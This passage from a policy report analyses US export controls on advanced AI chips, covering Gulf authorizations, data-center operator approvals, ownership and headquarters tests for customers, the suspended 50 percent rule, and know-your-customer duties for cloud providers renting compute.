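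The cap keeps China's supply of a given chip below America's, but it rises with every American sale, and each new eligible product gets its own allowance. It also does not limit how many chips one Chinese operator can collect, and that number matters more for training a large model than the national total does.

### Approvals in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are the clearest examples of the US government approving particular operators. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a partnership that would reportedly let the UAE buy up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the first license that followed was for data centers American companies would run in the UAE and included no chips for G42, the leading Emirati AI company.

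The US Commerce Department went further on November 19, 2025, when it authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At 60,000 TPP per chip, that is 2.1 billion TPP for each company, compared with the roughly 1.6 billion that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national operator at the time.

Little is public about what the two companies promised in return. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says they must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but outsiders cannot tell whether these resemble the conditions in the Diffusion Rule or are much weaker. The security agreement that accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 gives some idea of what Washington wanted. It was binding and developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments, and G42 had already said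 it was removing Chinese equipment.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE out of two groups subject to tighter controls and into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. The final rule (BIS, 2026) made more license exceptions available to the UAE government and approved companies. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains that these exceptions allow shipments of advanced AI chips and servers, with some limits. Exporters should check that the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. Companies in the UAE, including subsidiaries of American companies, can apply to join the list.

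This is advance approval, much like the VEU program. Its effect on rentals depends on whether a remote tenant counts as an "end user". If so, an approved operator could serve only other approved companies. If not, BIS has approved the operator but not its tenants, and has to rely on the operator's own conditions and the remote access rule.

### The case for approving operators

Supporters of operator approval can point out that few companies run large data centers, that those companies keep needing new chips, and that the government can withdraw approval. With a license for one shipment, BIS has its best chance to bargain before the chips leave, whereas an approved operator has to keep behaving well to receive the next delivery.

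The number of operators a licensing system covers depends on its threshold. BIS expected ten VEU applications, few enough to examine closely. But DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, half as many chips as the Johor operator has. A system that covered every data center able to do the same would include many ordinary cloud companies and some research institutes. A higher threshold would make the system manageable but leave out data centers that could train a very good model.

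A low threshold also creates a barrier to entry, because guards, security staff, outside assessments and half-yearly accounts cost a company with 4,000 chips much more per chip than a company with 400,000. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders reduced this problem by letting a new company import about 1,700 H100s a year without joining the program. That would have been a reasonable way to let small operators start, though a fast-growing operator would soon have needed approval.

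Large companies had advantages beyond cost. An American cloud company could use one universal approval in many countries, while a Malaysian competitor needed a separate approval for each country and an arrangement between its government and Washington. Only companies with national approval had to give BIS lists of their customers. US courts and regulators can reach American companies directly, which is a reason to trust them more. But if the purpose is to learn who uses the chips, it is hard to justify not collecting their customer lists too, because a Chinese company can rent from an American cloud as easily as from a Malaysian one.

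Some operators need new chips more than others. The Johor operator can run its H100s for years without another delivery, but to attract customers who are training new models, it will need newer chips, which do more work for the same electricity. The threat of cutting off new chips therefore puts the most pressure on a growing company and the least on one that is content with its existing business or can buy Chinese chips. The Diffusion Rule would have required approved operators to give up Chinese AI chips, making them more dependent on American supply and so easier to pressure.

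BIS can withdraw approval even from very large companies. In August 2025 it announced that it would end the VEU status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China at the end of the year, though it had not accused either company of breaking the conditions. Before the deadline, the United States gave both companies annual approvals instead, because cutting off their factories would have disrupted the world's supply of memory chips. A government may similarly hesitate to cut off a cloud company that serves hospitals and banks, so the threat is more credible against the Johor operator than against a very large company. Withdrawal also stops only future shipments, so chips already installed keep running unless the operator's own government intervenes.

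Because governments are involved, approval becomes a matter of political bargaining. The Commerce Department linked the G42 and Humain authorizations to wider AI partnerships with their countries, and *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the sales as part of a "Compute Diplomacy" approach. In July 2026 the UAE joined a favored country group, and four months later Malaysia became subject to a new license requirement. BIS cited the risk of diversion as the reason for the Malaysian decision. Government assurances do have practical value, since American officials generally need the host country's cooperation to inspect a data center. But when the conditions are secret, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether an operator got its chips because of its security or because of its government's investments. Publishing the conditions, with sensitive details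 removed, would answer much of this objection.

Weak auditing is the most serious objection, because the promises mean little if nobody checks them. Operators supply most of the information in the VEU reports. An inspector can count servers and compare the total with delivery records, but it is much harder to establish what the servers were doing three months earlier. An operator could deceive BIS by listing a tenant under its reseller's name and describing the work as "cloud services". Advance approval is therefore safest for a small number of operators that BIS has the staff to visit, and it becomes risky if BIS uses it mainly to process fewer applications.

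### Operating licenses for AI safety

Some people want governments to license large data centers even when no chip crosses a border. They worry that a company anywhere, including in the United States, could train an AI system that humans cannot control or that helps someone make weapons. An operating license, unlike an export rule, would cover a data center in Texas that trains a model for an American company.

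*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes separate licenses for operating large computing clusters, training advanced models, and using those models in applications. Separating the licenses is useful because it makes the data center operator responsible for what it can control, such as its hardware records and customer checks, and the developer responsible for the model.

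A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger, went much further. It would require countries to move clusters with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The Johor operator has 250 times that number. The threshold is low partly because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, and because a developer could otherwise divide its work among many small sites. It would also cover a very large number of companies and universities, so supporters could no longer argue that operators are few and would have to argue that the danger justifies inspecting them all.

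Other researchers would give operators duties without requiring a license. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud providers keep records, protect models, verify certain facts about their customers and help enforce the law. This would be cheaper and easier to introduce than licensing, but a regulator would usually discover an unsafe operator only after it had started work. A license would let the regulator stop it beforehand.

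The United States came closest to general oversight with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, including their location and total computing power. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s running 16-bit operations to reach that threshold, so the Johor operator would have been far below it even if it had been in the United States. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

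No country has adopted ControlAI's operating license or the draft treaty. Some countries license data centers for other reasons. China, for example, requires a telecommunications license to run a commercial one. Such a system gives a regulator a list of operators and the power to shut them down, but it would need new technical standards and inspectors who understand AI training before it could serve AI safety.

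## Who the customer is: headquarters, parent companies and hidden owners

Most of the American controls depend on who uses the chips, which a government could not learn even from a complete list of data center operators. A customer can also be Chinese in several senses. It might be registered in Singapore, run from Shanghai, owned by investors in five countries, and renting chips for somebody else.

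### Seven possible tests

A government could use any of these facts to decide whether a customer is restricted:

| Test | What decides | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the users are | A Shanghai company's engineers working in Singapore |
| Registration | Where the company is incorporated | Alibaba, whose top company is registered in the Cayman Islands |
| Headquarters | Where senior managers run the company | Managers split between two countries |
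| Ultimate parent | Where the company at the top of the chain has its headquarters | A company that belongs to a person |
| 50 percent ownership | Whether blacklisted companies own at least half | A blacklisted owner with 49 percent |
| Control | Who can make the company's main decisions | Control through a private agreement |
| Acting for another | Who the chips are really for | A reseller with hundreds of clients |

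Registration is the easiest of these to check and the least useful. The top holding companies of Tencent and ByteDance are also registered in the Cayman Islands, which are not in Country Group D:5, so a rule based on registration would miss three of the Chinese companies that reportedly rent or plan to rent the most chips abroad.

The remote access rule classifies customers by their headquarters and ultimate parent. Morrison Foerster points out that Hong Kong counts as part of China, while the rule names Macau separately. A headquarters is normally the place from which senior managers run a company. The US Supreme Court called this the "nerve center" in *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts can hear a lawsuit, and warned that a mail drop or a bare office would not qualify. BIS doesn't have to follow that decision, but the same test would be a sensible way to handle a customer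 whose Singapore headquarters is only a rented desk.

The tests can give different answers for the same people. Suppose engineers at a German carmaker's Shanghai office use 1,000 of the Johor operator's H100s. If they work for a Chinese subsidiary, the customer is headquartered in China, and the operator needs a license even though the ultimate parent is German. If they work for a branch, which is legally part of the German company, the customer is headquartered in Germany, and the operator apparently needs no license.

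### The headquarters test and the May 2026 guidance

In November 2023, chip sales became subject to a test based on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips to a different section of the EAR. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, sellers could not tell whether the headquarters test still applied.

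BIS answered a year later, saying in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, that the requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of places where a seller cannot rely on the buyer's location. The Johor operator would have needed a license to sell 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary in September 2025, whatever it thought BIS meant by non-enforcement.

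The move between sections also changed what BIS has to prove. Under the 2023 wording, the seller had to have "knowledge" of where the buyer or its parent was headquartered. In the new section liability is strict, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, so a seller can break the rule without knowing it. The November 2026 rule amended that section again, though BIS describes the requirement as still in force. If liability is still strict, a seller has violated the rule if the Singapore company buys 1,000 H100s from it by lying about its parent. But if the company uses the same lie to rent them from the Johor operator, the operator's chip supplier is liable under section 744.24 only if the supplier had knowledge.

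The guidance created a problem for data centers that had bought chips during the year of confusion. General Prohibition Ten broadly forbids a company to use, store or service an item if it knows that someone exported it illegally. A Chinese-owned data center operator in Johor might have learned on May 31 that its supplier had needed a license, and that it could no longer lawfully use its servers. BIS therefore added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR.

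Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". The term presumably covers a cloud company with staff, outside customers and a history before 2025, but not a shell that a Chinese company set up during the pause to collect chips. A data center in Malaysia that serves only its parent in Shanghai is harder to classify, because the operation is real but the reason for putting it in Malaysia may not be genuine.

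The reprieve also covers only chips that an operator already has. New purchases still need a license, as would a sale of the old chips to a sister company. Suppliers get no amnesty. BIS referred them to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig thinks may signal closer enforcement. Letting operators keep using their chips was probably right, because a shutdown would have punished them for confusion that BIS had created. But a bank would be unwise to lend against these chips, because BIS has allowed their use only "until further notice".

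### The suspended 50 percent rule

The Entity List identifies restricted buyers by name. BIS traditionally treated a blacklisted company's subsidiary as "legally distinct" from it, so a subsidiary that was not on the list could generally keep buying. BIS can add the subsidiary later, but the parent company can register a new one in less time than a listing takes.

On September 29, 2025, BIS replaced this approach with the Affiliates Rule. A company automatically became subject to Entity List restrictions if one or more companies on the list owned a combined stake of at least 50 percent in it, directly or indirectly, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) adds that the rule applied the same threshold to a separate list of military end users.

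The arithmetic is less obvious than it looks. If one blacklisted company owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 20 percent, the firm is restricted. The rule also counts shares held by companies that are restricted only because of their own owners. So if a blacklisted company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, then B is restricted, although the blacklisted company's share of B's profits is only

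0.50 × 0.50 = 25 percent.

If the blacklisted company instead owns 49 percent of A, and A owns all of B, the blacklisted company's share of B's profits is 49 percent and neither A nor B is restricted. A fixed threshold is easy to apply once the ownership figures are known, but an owner with 51 percent of a firm can avoid the restriction by selling a 2 percent stake to a friendly buyer.

The 50 percent rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. It was due to return automatically when the year ended, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until January 10, 2027. The day the extension took effect, China announced that it would continue to suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities,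 also for two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) describes the Chinese decision as carrying out an agreement from the latest trade talks. As of early December 2026, the rule is still suspended, and whether it returns in January probably depends more on those talks than on what BIS has learned about subsidiaries.

The suspension weakens the blacklisting of Megaspeed and six related firms, described in Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). While it lasts, subsidiaries that are not among the seven listed firms are not automatically restricted. After January 10, the restriction would apply to any subsidiary at least half owned by Megaspeed. The rule covers a listed company's subsidiaries but not its parent, so the listing of Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, does not restrict Alibaba.

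BIS estimated that the first year of suspension would save only 245 license applications. That seems low, given how many subsidiaries the blacklisted companies have. Perhaps sellers tend to turn these subsidiaries down instead of applying for a license.

The 50 percent rule would matter less for rentals than for sales, because it restricts who may receive controlled items, and a tenant in Johor normally receives none. An operator whose customer is half owned by a blacklisted company still has good reason to be careful, since the operator's suppliers may refuse to deal with it.

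### Four versions of the Singapore company

Suppose the customer is registered in Singapore and wants 1,000 of the Johor operator's H100s, or 15.8 million TPP. Only the customer's ownership changes from case to case.

| The customer | Headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Half owned by blacklisted companies | Acting for a Chinese company | License needed to rent 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
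| Subsidiary of a Shanghai company | Yes | Only if the parent is blacklisted | Often | Yes |
| Independent firm with a 40 percent Shanghai investor | Probably not | No | Not on this evidence | Probably not |
| Firm whose founder moved from Shanghai to Singapore | Depends on who still works in Shanghai | No | Not on this evidence | Depends |
| Singapore-owned reseller with one Shanghai client | Only the client | No | Yes | If the client gets more than about 760 |

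The subsidiary is the case BIS had in mind, and the headquarters test handles it well. The 50 percent rule would cover it only if its Shanghai parent were on a blacklist, and most Chinese companies are not. Conversely, a firm wholly owned by a blacklisted Singapore company would be restricted under the 50 percent rule but would pass the headquarters test, because it has no parent in a D:5 country.

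It is harder to say whether a Shanghai investor with 40 percent of the shares is an "ultimate parent", because the answer depends on whether BIS counts shares or looks at control. In ordinary usage, a parent company holds a majority of the votes or controls the subsidiary in some other way. Forty percent of the shares is not a majority, but it can easily be a majority of the votes cast. If the other 60 percent belongs to many small shareholders and only half of those shares are voted, the investor has 40 votes out of 70, or 57 percent. It outvotes everyone else whenever fewer than two-thirds of the other shares are voted. It may also have a contract that lets it appoint the chief executive.

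The Bureau of Industry and Security does expect operators to look for such an investor. The remote access rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes finding out whether any person or company in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even through other companies. The rule sets no minimum stake, so the Johor operator must find out about the 40 percent stake (and in principle about a 4 percent one) and decide for itself whether that stake matters.

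A control test would deal with the investor more sensibly. The US committee that reviews foreign investments considers whether a foreign investor can decide important matters at a company, and it sets no fixed ownership percentage. But that committee can demand shareholder agreements and has months to read them. A cloud company in Johor would rely on whatever documents the customer chose to provide, and two careful operators could reach opposite conclusions about the same firm.

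Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If a founder who makes such a move owns the Singapore company personally, it has no parent company, and the headquarters test depends on where its managers work, not on the founder's citizenship. This seems like good policy, because the United States has little to gain from treating people who leave China as if they had stayed.

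Now suppose that 200 of the company's engineers are still in Shanghai. Foreign companies usually employ staff in China through a local subsidiary, which is headquartered there. If the subsidiary's engineers use the 1,000 chips, the operator needs a license because it is supplying computing power "to or for" a Chinese company. A customer that has moved its founder but not its engineers may not realize this, and the operator would have to know who employs the people logging in.

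The reseller passes every ownership test, so whether the operator needs a license depends on how much computing power the reseller passes on. If 800 of its 1,000 chips go to the client in Shanghai, the client has about 12.6 million TPP and the operator needs a license. If only 700 do, the client has 11.1 million TPP and the operator doesn't need one. A similar arrangement may have existed in Johor. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, ran Nvidia chips in a data center there on behalf of Alibaba. Checking Speedmatrix's shareholders would not have revealed who the chips were for.

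### An experiment with shell companies

Ownership tests are only useful against a dishonest customer if somebody can check who owns it. The best evidence on whether such checks work comes from efforts to stop money laundering. International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to establish who those clients are. This includes firms that set up shell companies, which are legal entities with little or no business of their own.

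For *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report that they expanded into a book in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether company-formation firms check who their customers are. Posing as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random. Some appeared to come from low-risk countries, while others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

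In 48 percent of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, meaning certified copies of documents such as a passport. This includes the 22 percent in which they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens were much stricter than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the most lax. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering a premium made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

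These are shares of replies, and many firms never answered, in some cases perhaps because they disliked the request. The researchers also stopped before buying anything, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Both points make the typical firm look worse than it may be. They do much less to rescue the system, because a client who wants to stay anonymous needs only one careless firm. If each reply has an independent 22 percent chance of coming from a firm that asks for nothing, the chance of finding at least one in five replies is

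1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 71 percent.

With ten replies it is about 92 percent.

### Ownership registers

Since then, many governments have set up registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. But in 2022 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, reported poor results across 120 countries and territories. Only 52 percent had the laws needed to identify companies' real owners, and only 9 percent identified them effectively.

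Britain has tried fairly hard to identify company owners, but its registers still have large gaps. It opened a public register of company owners in 2016, but for years accepted companies' filings without checking them, and began to require identity checks only in November 2025. It also has a register of foreign companies that own British property. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani et al., 2023) found that ownership information was missing or not public for about 70 percent of the properties the register covered. In most cases nobody had broken the law, because it did not require much of the information or kept it private, particularly for trusts.

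Elsewhere, access to ownership information has shrunk. The European Union's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. Singapore keeps a central register of company controllers, but only public agencies can search it. The Johor operator can buy a list of the Singapore company's direct shareholders. If the shareholder is a company in an offshore center that publishes nothing, the operator can't trace ownership any further unless the customer cooperates.

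Even a perfect ownership register would not quite fit the export rules. Registers usually record individuals who hold more than 25 percent of a company, while the headquarters test depends on which company is at the top of the ownership chain and where its managers work. A large Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders may have no individual owner to register, though its headquarters is easy to find. A register might also correctly name a Singapore resident as the owner of a company whose managers all work in Shanghai.

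### From shell companies to clouds

The 48 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many cloud operators would accept a disguised customer. A company-formation firm sells a cheap product by email and may never hear from the client again. By contrast, renting 760 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour costs about $13.3 million. An operator could investigate such a customer for $50,000, less than half a percent of the first year's revenue. The operator would also negotiate with the customer's engineers, receive its payments and see where it logged in from, so it would have far more evidence than a passport scan.

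The finding that firms asked fewer questions when the client offered more money is more worrying, because a customer with $13 million to spend offers much more than the researchers did. The experiment also bears on clouds more directly, because the Singapore company that approaches the operator may have been set up by a firm that never asked who its client was. Its certificate of incorporation would be genuine but would prove only that the company exists.

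The known large rentals offer little evidence of whether Chinese customers will conceal their identity now. Megaspeed's own records named Apex as a customer, and INF Tech was already lined up when Indosat bought its chips in Indonesia. But renting to a Chinese company was generally lawful then, so there was little reason to hide it. Since November 19, 2026, a Chinese customer that wants more than about 760 H100s has had a strong reason to disguise its identity.

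## What an operator must know and check about its customers

If the Singapore company hides its Shanghai parent, the Johor operator could rent the company 1,000 H100s without learning who the real customer is. Whether the operator has broken the law depends on what it knew and, to some extent, how hard it tried to find out.

### What counts as knowledge

The remote access rule depends on what a company has "knowledge" of, which the EAR define more broadly than ordinary English. The term covers certainty and near certainty, but also "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or willfully avoided learning more.

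BIS has not put a number on "high probability". An operator probably does not have knowledge if it sees a one-in-ten chance that a customer's parent company is in Shanghai, and it does if it sees a nine-in-ten chance. Between those, a lot depends on what the operator's employees wrote in their emails.

Willful avoidance is different from ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if it believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. BIS need not apply the same test, but it is a useful guide. An operator that never thought to ask about parent companies has been careless, but one that suspects a customer has a parent in Shanghai and tells its sales staff not to ask has willfully avoided the fact.

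BIS warns exporters in its guidance that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, even if managers don't know it. If a support engineer in Johor spends a week fixing a training job with people who say they work in Shanghai, the operator will have trouble claiming ignorance, even if nobody told the sales department.

Other parts of export control law use different standards of fault:

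| Standard | When the operator is at fault | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever the customer turns out to have a Chinese parent | Selling chips to such a customer, as Hogan Lovells reads the rules |
| Negligence | If a careful operator would have found out | Possibly remote access, if the House version of RASA becomes law |
| Knowledge | If it knew or was aware of a high probability | The remote access rule |
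| Willfulness | If it also knew it was acting unlawfully | Criminal prosecutions |

The second row is marked "possibly" because the House bill is oddly drafted. It covers both knowing and negligent access by a foreign person. Read literally, this describes the customer's state of mind, and it is hard to see how a customer could rent 1,000 chips negligently. BIS would probably have to decide in its own rules whether an operator's carelessness is enough.

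The knowledge standard protects an operator deceived by a customer's good forgeries until the operator learns the truth. If it discovers the customer's Shanghai parent company in March and renews the contract in April, it renews with knowledge. If it lets the existing contract run, the law is less clear, and the safe course is to cut the customer to 750 chips while applying for a license.

### Red flags

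Knowledge is a standard for judging a company's conduct afterwards and does not itself specify what the company must check beforehand. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the EAR, an exporter has traditionally had no general duty to verify what its customer says unless there are warning signs, or "red flags". If there are, the exporter must ask questions and resolve the suspicion before going ahead.

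Many of BIS's red flags are ordinary signs of a suspicious deal. For example, a customer may refuse to explain what it wants the product for, order a product that doesn't fit its business, have little business history, or offer cash for something expensive. BIS wrote these red flags with shipments in mind, but most also apply to cloud services.

Suppose the Singapore company describes itself as an advertising startup with 12 employees. It wants to rent 1,000 H100s for a year, which costs about $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the first payment comes from a bank in Shanghai. The size of the order and the source of the money are both red flags, but neither is a violation, and the startup may just have a rich investor.

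The operator should ask who is paying and why. If the company produces an investment agreement, a shareholder list and a plausible account of what it will train, the operator may be able to resolve the suspicion, record its reasons and go ahead. If the company says its funding is confidential, the suspicion remains, and the operator should refuse the order or take it to BIS. Going ahead anyway would be good evidence of conscious disregard.

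Working hours and login addresses are weak evidence of where a customer's engineers are based. Johor, Singapore and Shanghai keep the same time, so working hours can't show which of the three the engineers are in. A login from a Singapore address may come through a relay server there, and one from Shanghai may belong to an employee on a business trip.

The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28 specifically for cloud providers. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security told IaaS providers to be suspicious if they were helping a company from outside the United States and its partner countries train a model whose weights fell under entry 4E091. The provider was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it risked having "aided and abetted" a violation.

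Red flag 28 would seldom have come up in Johor. Entry 4E091 covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and all 4,000 of the operator's H100s, running at 40 percent utilization, would need about two years to perform that many. BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, so the flag no longer applies to any models, although its reasoning could still apply to other controlled files.

An operator that can't resolve a red flag is supposed to be able to ask BIS, but that may be getting harder. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) says the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry.

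### The May 2025 guidance

On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on the use of AI chips to train models. The statement explained how existing end-use controls could apply to cloud computing in three situations, without creating a new license requirement. A supplier could need a license to ship chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a company from a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that already had the chips could need a license to begin such training, and a US person could need one to support it.

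The guidance has no minimum amount of computing power. If the Johor operator knows that a customer is using 50 H100s to train a model for Chinese military intelligence, the operator may need a license, even though 50 chips are far below the threshold in the remote access rule. The operator would not need a license if a Chinese company used the same chips to train a shopping assistant.

An operator will find it much harder to learn what a customer's model is for than who the customer's parent company is. A model that sorts satellite pictures of crops can probably learn to sort pictures of airfields, and the customer may not have decided yet how it will use the model. The policy statement therefore gave operators a reason to refuse obviously military customers but little help with ordinary ones. In November 2026 BIS largely avoided this difficulty for big rentals, where it is enough to know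 who the customer is and how much it is renting.

BIS published a companion document in May 2025 for companies that sell chips. Its red flags included a customer that had no business in such chips before the 2022 controls, and a data center that could not show it had the infrastructure to run them. The infrastructure check is a good test for diversion, because a buyer that has no electricity supply for its 4,000 H100s will presumably send them elsewhere. It would not identify a data center that rents its chips to Chinese companies, because that data center needs power and cooling to run them.

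### Due diligence under the remote access rule

The remote access rule appears to go further than the old guidance. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its due diligence duty, including the search for owners in D:5 countries or Macau, applies to chip exporters and foreign chip factories as well as data centers. They apparently have to check every customer, not only when something looks suspicious.

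This fits awkwardly with a license requirement based on knowledge. Suppose the operator never checks the Singapore company, which turns out to have an owner in Singapore. The operator has been careless, but no restricted company has received any computing power, and BIS probably could not penalize the operator for poor due diligence alone. If the owner turns out to be in Shanghai, though, BIS can use the missing check as evidence that the operator avoided the facts. Due diligence is therefore close to compulsory in practice, whatever its exact legal status.

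Exporters and operators have to check at different times. A server maker mainly has to check before the sale, when it can ask the data center operator for the names of customers that have already signed up and a promise about later ones. An operator with no customers yet can only describe its plans. In the Indonesian case, INF Tech was lined up as a customer before Indosat bought its racks. Today, a seller who knew that would need a license.

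The operator has to keep checking, because a new customer or a takeover can create a license requirement long after the servers arrive. Latham & Watkins had already advised cloud companies to prepare for RASA by considering customer screening, contract protections, checks on where logins come from and logs of who uses what. A useful contract would require the tenant to report any change of ownership and name any company it resells capacity to. It would also let the operator cut off a tenant that refuses to answer.

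### A full customer check

Banks have done this kind of work for decades under the name "know your customer", or KYC. A full scheme for the Johor operator would have seven steps:

1. **Identify the customer.** The operator records the company's name, registration number and address, who signs for it and how it will pay.
2. **Verify the answers.** It compares them with Singapore's company register and with the name on the bank account. For a contract worth millions, somebody should also visit the office.
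3. **Find the owners.** It follows the shareholdings to the top company and establishes where that company's managers work.
4. **Screen the names.** It compares the company, its owners and its directors with the Entity List and other blacklists. Chinese names need care because English spellings vary, so a search for one spelling can miss a listed person.
5. **Watch for changes.** It keeps a running total of TPP for each customer and looks again when the owner, the source of payment or the pattern of logins changes.
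6. **Keep records.** The EAR generally require five years of records, which should include the reasons for clearing a red flag.
7. **Report.** Banks send reports of suspicious activity to the US Treasury. Cloud providers have no equivalent duty, though Gottheimer's June 2026 bill would let them report suspicions to Commerce voluntarily.

The third step is often the hardest because of problems with shell companies and ownership registers. An operator has its biggest advantage over a bank in the fifth step. A bank may have seconds to stop a transfer, but a training run lasts for weeks, so the operator can still interrupt it after a slow investigation.

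### Where the idea came from

The first proposals to apply know-your-customer (KYC) rules to cloud providers targeted hackers, who rent servers under false names and abandon them after an attack. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

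In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt most developers. Providers would check customers above it and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They also wanted the threshold to change as AI developed, and other countries to adopt similar schemes.

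*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and other colleagues, gives cloud providers a larger role as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, somewhat like banks between governments and people who move money. In export control, governments have adopted the threshold and the customer checks in a narrower form. Egan and Heim were concerned with dangerous AI from any developer, while the remote access rule targets only companies from particular countries. The 2026 conditions on H200 sales to China also require buyers to screen remote users. The United States has come closest to the broader scheme in a proposal it never finished.

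### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added AI training to the 2021 plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed in January, combined the order and the plan.

Each American IaaS provider would have needed a written customer identification program. The provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account, then verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was a person who controlled the customer or held at least 25 percent of it. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

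A provider would have to make sure that its foreign resellers ran identification programs too, since resellers often hold the only record of the user. If it knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. Every year, providers would certify their programs to Commerce and state how many foreign customers they had not verified and when they planned to close those accounts.

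The second part of the proposal would have required providers to report any transaction they knew of that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and the training run. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later, but Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3. Under that threshold, a provider would not have had to report the training of V3, one of the most important Chinese models of 2024, even if DeepSeek had trained it in the United States.

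The proposal was based on the president's emergency economic powers, so violations could have brought civil fines of about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations could have brought up to 20 years in prison.

The proposal would not have covered the Johor operator, which is Malaysian. BIS also said that a US provider's foreign subsidiary did not count as a US provider. The proposal was therefore strongest for data centers in the United States, where the remote access rule is weakest.

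BIS appears never to have finished the rule. In February 2026, an online tracker's entry for *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) showed no matching final rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, removing the main basis for the training reports but leaving the 2021 order on customer identity in place.

### What the checks would cost

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, criticized the proposal in its public comments. BIS had estimated that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey of banks in which a single know-your-customer (KYC) review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells KYC software and has an interest in making manual reviews look slow, but $39 would still hardly cover the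 work of tracing an offshore shareholder.

A $4,500 review is negligible for a tenant that rents 760 H100s, but for a customer renting a small server at $50 a month, even a $500 review would use up ten months' revenue. The coalition had good reason to object, because the proposal defined IaaS so broadly that the coalition feared blogging platforms would have to check their users. A threshold like the one in the remote access rule resolves most of this objection, although operators still have to check enough to notice when several small accounts belong to one customer.

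The time a review takes may be a bigger problem than its cost. Operators with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get licenses, and a review at the slow end of the survey's range would take more than twice that long.

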